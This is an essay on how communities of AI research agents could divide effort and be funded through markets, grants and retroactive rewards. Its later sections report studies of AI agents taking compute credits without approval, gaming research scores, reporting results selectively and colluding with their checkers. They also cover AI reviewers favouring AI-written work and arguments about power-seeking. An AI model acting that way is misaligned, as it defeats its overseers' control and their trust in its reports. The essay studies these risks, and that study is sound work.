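Philosophers have used simulations to study how a research community should search. "Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor" (2009), by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, models the possible approaches to a topic as places on a map, where higher ground means more significant results. The simulated scientists can see only the places near them. Followers prefer approaches that others have tried with success, while mavericks avoid approaches that anyone has tried. Mavericks found far more than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population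 of followers made the followers more productive.

The result has not held up well. In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors behind it and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. The best strategy depends on the landscape. If good approaches lie close together, a scientist who always avoids explored areas will move away from them.

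Tests with AI agents give better evidence that variety helps, at least when the goal is fixed. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 attempts at 75 machine-learning competitions. Stronger agents tended to start with more varied ideas. Agents based on the three better language models considered an average of 3.5 types of machine-learning model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for agents based on the other three.

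That could mean that better models just have more ideas, so the team also ran an experiment. They told some agents to propose similar ideas and encouraged others to vary theirs. The agents told to propose similar ideas considered at most two types of model on 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the others. The share of their attempts that won a medal was also lower, by 6.9 percentage points with one agent design and 8.4 with another. Variety evidently helped the agents find good methods, but people had chosen every problem, so the experiment doesn't show that agents should spread out over different problems.

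Using different models is another way to get variety. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, a system in which agents from several model families share a goal and a growing literature but choose their own directions within that goal, without a coordinator. On 12 construction problems in mathematics and two further case studies, the agents found new results for five problems, including new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. They also proved theorems explaining why some of their constructions worked. So freedom to choose needn't lead to unproductive crowding, though people had again picked the problems, and the result doesn't show how much the mixture of models contributed.

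### When should agents share results?

Communication prevents duplication, but it can also make everyone abandon a good idea at once. Suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the second figure. Four groups could test the new method ten times each. Each group has about a one in six chance of seeing four successes or fewer, which would make the new method look worse than the old one. If the first group reports such a result and the others give up before running their own tests, the community loses the better method. If each group finishes its own test before hearing from the others, the chance that all four get such a bad result is less than one in 1,000.

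Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion by simulating scientific communities. In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), communities in which scientists shared results with only a few others took longer to agree, but were more likely to agree on the better option. Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 stomach samples found no sign of bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. A community slower to trust the 1954 result might have cured many patients sooner.

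But in 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that restricting communication in Zollman's model helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two options are nearly equal or the community is small. When evidence is plentiful, not sharing it mostly wastes time.

Operators can choose what AI scientists share and when, which is much harder to do with people. Trials in the 936-agent study suggest that sharing early scores is risky. Sharing failed attempts may be safer, because a record of them saves other agents from repeating the work. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, 2026), agents form teams around hypotheses and keep such a record. Each agent should still record exactly what it tried, so that one badly run test doesn't lead the others to abandon a good idea.

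A system can also alternate between exploring and concentrating. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, and that giving them much more computing time didn't close the gap. Each run seemed to get stuck among similar solutions. Papailiopoulos proposes periodically splitting an agent into several copies that keep all the files but start with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, only the copy with the highest score continues, until the next split.

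Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this method raised the average score by 66% compared with one long run, and by 44% compared with the best of several independent runs, using the same amount of computing. It depends on a score that operators can trust after a fairly short time. If a promising direction took years to show results, the system would probably discard it at the first comparison.

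### When crowding makes sense

Sometimes all the agents should work on the same thing. In the example with two methods, one agent should try B only if B has more than about a 16% chance of being workable. Below that, a fourth agent adds more by working on A. All four should also work on A if B would be impossible with fewer than three agents. A particle accelerator has a similar minimum, since half of one can't do half of the experiments.

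Agents can also work on the same question without duplicating each other. Polanyi's jigsaw helpers all worked on one puzzle, but each added different pieces. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams tried to make a vaccine for the same virus, using several technologies that could fail for different reasons. The urgency justified giving one disease far more attention than usual, but not putting every team on the same vaccine design.

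Repeating a study exactly is worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with a drug that millions are about to take. Because copies of one model tend to share their errors, a check by a few agents based on different models, using fresh data, could be more informative than a hundred repeats by copies.

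## Can designed markets or grant systems replace the missing signals?

Someone who controls a thousand AI scientists can keep too many of them from working on the same question, but still has to decide which questions get laboratory time and compute. Two designs from 2026 would leave much of that decision to institutions built for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in scientific ideas, and *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a grant system that is already running. Both can gather what many agents know about a project's chances of success, but people still have to decide what that success would be worth.

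### Betting on scientific claims

The market design builds on *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), which argued that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular instead of right, and suggested that researchers bet on their claims. In a market for "idea futures", a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon pays $10 if a claim turns out to be true and the other pays $10 if it is false, so the bank takes no risk. Traders then buy and sell the coupons separately. If the first coupon sells for $3.20, the market's estimate is a 32% chance that the claim is true. A judge named in advance decides whether the claim is true, although most traders would sell before then.

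A funder can use such a market to buy an answer without choosing who will find it. In Hanson's example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions subsidising bets on it. Market prices imply a 4% chance of a relatively high mass. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment that lowers the chance to 0.1%. It quietly bets against the high mass, then publishes its result and makes $400,000 once other traders are convinced.

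Hanson later devised a standard way to pay the subsidy, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The funder runs an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. Someone who moves the price to an honest new estimate can expect to earn a fixed amount for each bit of Bayesian surprise. The neutrino experiment produces about 0.05 bits, so the foundation would have to pay about $8 million per bit for the laboratory to expect $400,000. Laboratories would have just as much reason to study the drying time of paint if the foundation offered the same amount per bit for it.

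### How well do the bets forecast?

Researchers have mostly tested these markets on whether published findings replicate, meaning that repeating the study gives the same result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Participants traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated. The final price was on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, compared with 66% for the average survey answer from the same people. That difference could be due to chance, but the market's errors were significantly smaller on average.

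The traders were too optimistic. Their prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Their predictions of failure were more reliable. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared markets with structured group discussions. On the 37 findings that other teams had tried to replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time and the discussions 68%. So the markets pool real knowledge, but perhaps not much more than a funder could get by asking the same people or letting them talk.

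Tomašev and colleagues would replace the human traders with AI agents, which could assess far more ideas. The evidence on AI forecasters is mixed. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems, using methods that included markets of artificial traders, and found that the systems couldn't tell findings that replicated from those that didn't. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, describes an all-AI market that predicted success for all 30 claims, with final prices clustered between about 0.62 and 0.76.

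Automated forecasts have since improved. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition in which teams forecast whether claims would replicate and were scored by their average squared error. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answered 50% would score 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. In the third round, 61% of the claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those they rated least likely.

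AI traders may well become better than human traders at predicting which findings will replicate. But a replication market can't rank research directions, because a finding can replicate and still be of no use or interest to anyone.

### From an idea to a payout

Suppose an AI agent thinks of a new solid material for batteries. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the idea would go through four stages:

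1. The agent registers the idea by computing a short code from its prompt, background material and experimental plan, and storing that code on a permanent public ledger. The code doesn't reveal the plan but can later prove who had it first.
2. Other AI agents act as critics and stake computing credits on whether the idea is sound and practical. Their bets set a price.
3. The agent turns its rights to the idea into a digital token and sells all or part of it to a laboratory that can test the material.
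4. If the test succeeds, a program automatically pays royalties to the agent that had the idea.

The third stage lets an organisation with plenty of compute but no laboratory specialise in ideas, while a robotic laboratory specialises in tests. Suppose the critics put the chance of success at 5%, a successful material would earn $20 million in licence fees, and the test costs $400,000. The idea is then worth up to 0.05 × $20 million − $400,000, or $600,000. If a critic spots a flaw that cuts the chance to 1%, the test would lose $200,000 on average, and no profit-seeking laboratory would run it.

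Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctions in which agents bid for whole bundles of resources, because an agent might otherwise win time on a measuring instrument but fail to get the chemicals it needs. Laboratories could fake a successful test, so instruments would sign their measurements cryptographically, and part of the payout would stay locked until an independent laboratory had repeated the result.

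All of this could make the 5% more accurate and the test more trustworthy. But the $20 million comes from what battery makers are expected to pay, so for applied research the design passes the market signal on to AI agents without replacing it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents guided by expected revenue would favour rich customers and neglect basic research, much as companies do now, so they add several other ways to pay for research.

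### Paying after the value is clear

One of these is retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for research after it is done, based on how valuable it proved to be. The rationale in Optimism's *RetroPGF2* is that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, which runs a network built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tested the idea by rewarding software and other projects that helped its users.

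A laboratory can't pay today's bills with a reward that may arrive in ten years, so Tomašev and colleagues would let AI scientists issue impact certificates. Each certificate is a claim on part of any future reward. Investors buy certificates early, which funds the laboratory's work, and they bear the loss if the reward never comes.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judges will pay 100 credits for a result, and otherwise they will pay nothing. Ignoring interest and risk, the certificate should sell for about 10 credits. If an investor finds evidence that the chance is really 20%, the price should rise to about 20 credits, which usefully moves money towards an experiment that is more likely to work.

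If new judges took over and valued the same result at 30 credits, the price would fall from 10 to 3, although nothing about the experiment had changed. If they cared only about paint, the price of certificates for paint research would rise. The price is a forecast of what the judges will pay, and even a perfect forecast can't show whether they are right. Hanson accepted a similar limit for his own proposal, writing that "any incentive mechanism must pick some arbiter of quality".

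Certificates work less well for basic research because the payout is delayed. If the judges won't decide for 20 years and investors want a 5% annual return, a certificate that will pay 10 credits is worth only 3.8 today. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want retroactive funding to supplement government grants, not replace them. They also concede that nobody has an objective way to measure the impact of a scientific idea.

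In the first round of Optimism's retro funding, 22 judges divided $1 million among 58 projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought the winners were good (*Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, 2021), but every major winner was a technology project, although the rules didn't require that. One of the other candidates was a Chinese-language site that translated technical articles. Buterin estimated that essentially none of the judges knew enough about the site and its readers to assess it.

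By the third round of Optimism's retroactive funding program, there were 145 judges and 643 projects. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports that Optimism hadn't defined "impact" in a way the judges could apply when voting. Projects needed votes from at least 17 judges, so applicants lobbied them, and some participants complained of a popularity contest. *Retro Funding S7* (cerv1.eth) explains that in one part of a later round, participants voted on formulas for scoring projects instead of on the projects themselves. This saved the judges from reviewing every project, but people still had to choose what the formulas would count.

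There is also little evidence that the promise of later payment changed what people worked on. After the second round, many recipients were surprised by their rewards, so they can't have been counting on them. Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended a 69% cut, partly because there was not yet evidence that the programme worked over the long run. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* lists the programme as paused. Basic science would probably be even harder to judge, because a theorem may go unused for decades, whereas software can attract users within months.

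### Guaranteed buyers, reserved computers and a levy

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a guaranteed minimum price if somebody develops it. Governments and health organisations have used such promises to encourage vaccines for poorer countries. Tomašev and colleagues propose turning them into automatic bounties for AI scientists.

Such a promise could make the earlier hypothetical drug viable, which had a 20% chance of helping 10 million patients but an expected loss of $90 million. If a sponsor promised to pay the company an extra $45 per patient, the company would expect to break even. The sponsor would pay $450 million if the drug worked and nothing if it failed.

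The purchase commitment replaces the missing customers, but the sponsor has to decide that the cure is worth $450 million and describe the product well enough for a judge to recognise it. A sponsor can write such a contract for a vaccine, but nobody could have written one for relativity before the theory existed.

Governments could also build public compute reserves, which are computing clusters set aside for basic research. Basic research projects would then not have to outbid drug and battery companies for computing time, but the operators would still need a rule for allocating it. Vouchers for priority access could reward work on neglected needs. An AI scientist that developed a treatment for a neglected disease would earn a voucher that it could use or sell.

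Finally, a small levy on licence fees from applied discoveries could pay for basic science. A 1% levy on $5 billion of annual fees would raise $50 million a year without an annual budget vote. But the levy depends on the market signal. If abundance or a collapse in most people's incomes cut licence fees by 90%, the levy would raise only $5 million for basic research, just when science most needed another source of direction.

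### A city of AI researchers

Asaria and colleagues at Transformer Lab chose grants over prices. They argue that bidding by AI agents rewards speed over quality and invites collusion. Their system, Research City, has about ten thousand AI researchers. A few hundred are principal investigators, long-lived agents that each keep a name, a memory and a public record. Some propose risky work, some extend earlier results, and some try to refute them. They belong to labs that share one pool of computing credit.

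A human "mayor" starts each cycle with a call for proposals that states a topic, a budget and a time limit. Every principal investigator in the invited labs either writes a proposal or files an argument against doing the work. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. One assesses whether the method could support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bold bet worth taking. Grants go to the highest-ranked proposals until the budget runs out. Each winner then directs about a hundred agents, and the results go into a library that later applicants can read.

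The mayor controls the calls, the invitations, the instructions to the judges, and the size of the pool, but never assigns a project to anyone. A human funding agency has similar power, except that the mayor can rewrite every reviewer's standards in an afternoon.

### What the first calls produced

Labs filed about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few dozen won grants. The method and value judges gave scores within a point of each other on average, but the boldness judge scored about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Either bold proposals were rare or the judge was too harsh. Asaria and colleagues suggest rescoring the same proposals with different instructions to find out which.

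If the system averaged the three scores, a judge who took 12 points off every proposal would leave the ranking unchanged. The weight given to each judge matters more. Suppose one proposal scores 80 for method, 80 for value and 50 for boldness, and another scores 70, 65 and 72. With equal weights, the first wins by 70 to 69. If boldness counts double, the second wins by about 70 to 65. The choice of weights depends on how much risk the funder wants to take, so more accurate judges can't settle it.

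The mayor's first direction was to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage at which they learn to predict text. The labs converged on "growth", which means enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but couldn't tell whether to count the compute used to train the small model. In response to a later call, a different lab proposed to rebuild the experiment and include that compute. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute.

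Other labs in the city tested the claim independently and didn't all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. The papers have had no outside review. Still, the grant system was useful here because the labs found that the accounting was the problem, which the mayor hadn't known.

It is unclear whether the institutions produced the city's results, because Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared the city with a central planner or with self-organising agents using the same amount of compute. They cite an earlier test in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. That result is encouraging, but the group was very small.

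The comparison would also need a measure of success. For pretraining, the obvious measure is how accurately a model predicts text for a given amount of compute. The mayor has also run an open call with no set direction, and labs used it to propose work on unrelated topics. In that case, the value judge has to decide whether each project is worth the resources it would use, based on whatever idea of worth it gets from its instructions and training.

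### Can the payoff emerge by itself?

"The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, suggests a reply to the argument that somebody must define the payoff. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no planner could collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, even if they don't know why it is scarce. Nobody has to decide for society how much each use of tin is worth, and a defender of idea markets could argue that nobody has to decide this for research either.

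Knowledge of what matters is scattered, which is a good argument against having one committee choose every project. The labs in Research City found a problem that the mayor had missed, and people with a chronic illness may know better than any health ministry which symptom most disrupts their lives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that patients pool their medical records and commission AI agents to study them, which would let many groups define payoffs for themselves.

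The price of tin reflects what people want because they spend their own money on things made with it. Many buyers define the payoff, each for a small part of the economy. If only AI agents traded, prices would lack that link to what people want. Hayek showed that a central authority needn't define the payoff, but he didn't show that prices can work without people's wants.

### Floods, collusion and unequal budgets

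Even with a sensible payoff, cheap AI labour could overwhelm either system. One small call for proposals in Research City drew nearly a hundred. If a grant is worth 1,000 credits to an agent and a proposal costs one credit to write, the agent gains on average by submitting any proposal with a better than one in 1,000 chance of winning. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit on proposals per lab, or a quick first screening. Optimism had the same problem with human applicants, and had to exclude 967 of the 1,594 in its third round. Buterin had earlier suggested a deposit that applicants would lose if nobody voted for them.

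Tomašev and colleagues want laboratories to sell negative results, but an agent could run thousands of pointless experiments to collect the fees. They would therefore require sellers to put up a stake and forfeit it if an audit found that the results were junk.

Stakes could also deter collusion. Suppose an AI scientist and the agent checking its work agree to approve a false result and share a locked payment of 100 credits. If getting caught means losing both the payment and a stake of 50 credits, they can expect to profit unless the chance of detection is at least two in three. Raising the stake to 400 credits lowers that threshold to 20%. Tomašev and colleagues would also assign checkers at random and hide whose work they are checking.

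Asaria and colleagues prevent applicants and judges from exchanging messages. They cite simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. Blocking messages isn't a complete defence, though. In one Research City project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

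Large stakes could exclude small laboratories, which may not be able to lock up 400 credits for years. Compute-rich organisations could also dominate the betting. Suppose one agent has 90 credits and thinks an idea has a 20% chance of success, while ten agents with one credit each think it has an 80% chance. If they all bet in proportion to their budgets, the price will settle at about 26%.

If the rich agent keeps misjudging which experiments will work, it will lose credits to the others and eventually run out, so later prices will depend less on its opinion. But markets don't correct priorities this way. An agent whose owner wants research on paint can keep buying it for as long as the owner pays.

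## Could AI systems turn the research agenda toward their own ends?

A market or grant system can work as designed while the research drifts away from the people who pay for it. Suppose a foundation gives AI scientists 1,000 units of compute to study malaria. If they spend 700 units on building better AI models, the foundation has mostly bought AI research. A self-serving agenda is a set of research priorities that favours the resources, capabilities or evaluations of the AI systems choosing it over the ends of the people it is meant to serve. Nobody has to intend it. It could come about in at least four ways, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

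| How it could happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An AI scientist picks topics that reflect its own working conditions | Suggestive, from one series of runs without controls |
| AI evaluators favour AI-written work, or AI as a subject | Fairly strong for AI-written text in experiments, mixed in real peer review, limited for research topics |
| An AI scientist gathers compute and capability because they help with almost any goal | A plausible argument, with few signs of it in behaviour |
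| An AI system deliberately steers research towards a goal its developers didn't intend | No direct evidence |

### Topics that mirror the working conditions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what an AI scientist would choose to study. A person set the research area in a sentence or two. An AI agent then listed candidate questions, picked one, did the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. Fujimura did 13 development runs, changing the instructions between them, before settling on a final design.

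In the tenth run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had placed similar limits on the run itself, and Fujimura thinks the agent drew its topics from them. That may be right, but the instructions had also set computer science as the field, where caching is an ordinary topic, and the same model had proposed similar questions in the previous run.

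The instructions also named the people or systems that the paper was for, and the topics changed along with the readers:

| Run | Model | Stated readers | Candidates about AI behaviour or research practice | Candidates about societal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Future AI research agents | 16 of 19 | 0 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Future AI research agents | 15 of 18 | 1 |
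| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Future AI research agents | 4 of 15 | 0 |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | People working in computer science | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | People working in computer science | 3 of 15 | 0 |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | People working on the problem | 0 of 15 | 14 |

Before the eleventh run, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added one sentence suggesting themes such as using open data to find societal problems. Fourteen of the 15 candidates then concerned societal problems, and the agent switched from studying caches to studying PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, in drinking water.

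That one sentence may not explain the whole change, because the same revision also told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits and named new readers. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the sentence. The model, its software environment and other parts of the instructions also changed across the series. The eighth run, for example, had the same stated readers as the two before it but a different model, and the share of candidates about AI behaviour or research practice fell from over 80% to 27%. Fujimura also sorted the candidates into categories without an independent check.

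A separate AI management agent also helped set the area. It wrote an assessment after each development run, and these assessments led to the next version of the instructions, which Fujimura approved.

### Five runs with fixed instructions

For the evaluation, Fujimura froze the instructions, which now asked for a new technology applied to a societal problem. Fujimura planned to count five runs after a pilot, but after seeing three of the results decided to count the pilot and drop the last run. Fujimura reports this as a departure from the plan.

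All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. Of the 77 candidate questions, none was about AI or research practice. They covered nine fields, led by the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12). Only seven concerned health. The five chosen questions were about:

- detecting changes in tree cover from satellite data
- estimating the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together
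- measuring changes in the diversity of Swiss crops
- finding small wetlands on maps
- matching wetlands with similar water conditions

Four of the studies used numerical summaries of satellite images produced by AI models, and one such model, AlphaEarth, was on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs. The instructions explain much of this, because they required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, and few technologies have both. So an agenda can be about society and still favour questions that suit AI tools, even if the agent has no preference for AI.

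The results were modest. Two of the five main findings were null or negative, and in the crop study a forecast of no change beat every method the agent tried. Two outside AI reviewers gave the papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 and rated their novelty at 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. No human reviewers have assessed the papers yet.

### Preference or suggestibility?

A preference for AI topics should persist when the instructions change, but Fujimura's agents mostly changed topics with their instructions. One model went from storage to drinking water in consecutive runs. In the first development run, which had no set field, the agent listed two mathematical questions, picked one and finished in about 12 minutes. These runs fit suggestibility better than preference, although the difference between the two models in runs 7 and 8 suggests some models may lean towards AI topics more readily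 than others.

The AI systems' suggestibility is only partly reassuring, because it lets people correct the agenda with little effort but also means that a storage limit might redirect it by accident.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) looked for preferences more directly by giving agents no task. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory, a way to message the operator, and a prompt telling them they could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents built projects, such as an algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails. The other 11 runs were mainly about the agents themselves. In four of these they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

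The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

The prompt may have encouraged the introspection, since each agent was told that it was autonomous and existed in cycles, and had little else to look at. These models are also well behind the best available now. But if a laboratory left its AI scientists idle with an instruction to explore, they could often end up studying AI agents, even if none of them tried to gain anything.

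### Do AI reviewers favour AI work?

Funders will probably need AI reviewers if AI scientists write most of the proposals, so a bias in those reviewers could affect the whole agenda. An early experiment, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), found that language models mostly preferred AI-written descriptions of products and papers to human-written ones. It warned that AI agents making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

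Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested this on research plans. For each of eight projects, one researcher and three AI models wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Reviewers then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them:

| Reviewer | Average for human plans | Average for AI plans |
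|---|---|---|
| Four human scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The AI reviewers gave the human plans about the same scores as the scientists did, so general leniency can't explain the gap. The gap was largest for clarity and structure and smallest for the choice of methods, which suggests that style explains much of it. Its exact size is uncertain because there were only eight projects, but a gap this large could decide most funding contests. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, an AI plan with a one-point advantage would beat an equally good human plan about nine times in ten.

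The reviewers didn't favour plans from their own developer's models. Both gave ChatGPT's plans their highest average score. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing in the data from the 2024 experiment. A funder therefore probably won't cancel out the bias by mixing models from different companies.

Evidence from real peer review is less worrying. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences. In data from one conference, reviews written with AI help scored papers higher than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted ones. When the team compared different reviews of the same paper, this apparent favouritism of 0.38 points shrank to about 0.10, which could be chance.

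Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Their data mostly cover reviews by people who used AI, so they are weaker evidence about a system with no people in it. When the team had GPT-4o write whole reviews, the model gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10, whatever its quality.

A preference for AI writing would change which topics get funded if people and AI systems proposed different questions, because the people's questions would lose more often. In the physics study, the human and AI plans were for the same projects, so the preference couldn't affect the choice of topic.

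AI reviewers may also favor some topics over others. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers and 100 AI-written papers on matching subjects. Three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers between 0.14 and 0.33 points more on a ten-point scale. They also scored papers about AI's failures and risks 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than paired papers proposing new methods, although human reviewers had given both the same score. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to prefer positive responses. If so, AI reviewers could shift money away from research on AI's faults even if they have no tendency to protect AI.

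A weakness of the simulation is that its AI papers contained predicted results instead of real ones. When people compared the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers' scores most favoured the AI paper, they preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. But the team chose those pairs for their extreme scores, so the result overstates how much people and AI reviewers usually disagree.

AI systems may also be biased for or against topics unrelated to AI. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work on patients, surveys and students. The articles may have differed in quality, but the other model, Gemma 3 27B, scored machine-learning research relatively higher than GPT-OSS-120B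 did, so at least one of the two must be biased. A funder that relied on GPT-OSS-120B might move money away from studies of patients, which is the opposite of what a need-based signal would do.

Models can also overestimate what AI is worth. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, careers, degrees and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of their top-five lists and usually came first. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by 10%, although the real difference between matched jobs was under 3%. The experiments didn't cover research, but an AI scientist that made the same mistake when estimating the value of information would rank AI projects too high.

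AI systems' bias toward their own ideas may be smaller when there is a result to predict. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had models forecast the outcomes of experiments, including some they had proposed themselves. The models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Funders could therefore ask AI reviewers to forecast results instead of asking which proposal is better, and then score the forecasts against what happened, as prediction markets do.

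### Why compute helps with almost any goal

An AI scientist doesn't need to care about AI to spend its budget on AI research. Suppose it has ten years to study malaria and can spend some of them improving its own efficiency first. Each year of AI research raises the speed of all its later work by a fixed percentage:

| Gain from each year of AI research | Best number of years to spend on AI research | Malaria research done, in years at the original speed |
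|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 or 5 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 7 or 8 | 51.3 |

At 50%, the best plan for malaria is to work on AI for most of the decade. The same would be true if the goal were to prove theorems or study how paint dries. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued more generally that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

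*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the argument that AI agents will seek power because it is useful for many different goals. It models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random. Tarsney finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, more compute would help an AI scientist prove theorems, while more laboratory time might be more useful for malaria research. The argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and argues that the leading defences of the argument don't support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious threat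 to humanity.

The table also shows that when the gain is only 10%, an AI scientist trying to do as much malaria research as possible would do no AI research. Efficiency gains also help less if laboratory tests or clinical trials hold up the work.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models for this kind of behaviour on ordinary computer work. In one task, an agent had to prevent a shortage of cloud computing and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Agents took shortcuts like this in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%) across seven tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. The rate rose by almost 16 percentage points when the permitted route was blocked, so the agents mostly broke the rules when they couldn't finish the task otherwise.

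This shows that some agents will take resources to complete a task, which isn't the same as building up resources for general use. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) adds that text that sounds power-seeking doesn't establish that a model has a matching internal goal.

### Deliberate steering and gamed scores

An AI system with its own goal could recommend research that served that goal and give other reasons for it. To an outsider, this might look the same as bad taste or a sincere mistake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite tests in which models got around human oversight, but those tests didn't involve choosing research topics.

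The closest evidence comes from agents that pursue a score too literally. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 Anthropic project in which nine AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000, while two people reached 0.23 in seven days.

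The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The team had predicted none of these exploits, and new ones appeared after it tried to block them. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods at the scale of a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. These results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on such scores, but the exploits are weak evidence that the agents had an agenda of their own, because the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them.

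Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientist systems for several kinds of bad practice. When the systems could choose which datasets to test a method on, they often favoured datasets on which earlier methods had done well or took the first few listed, but they didn't pick datasets that made their own methods look better. But both systems chose which experiments to report partly by how well they scored on the final test data. This makes weak research directions look better than they are, and people might then fund more work on them.

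### How drift could happen without intent

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, voters and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to people. Each replacement can make sense by itself, because the AI is cheaper or better.

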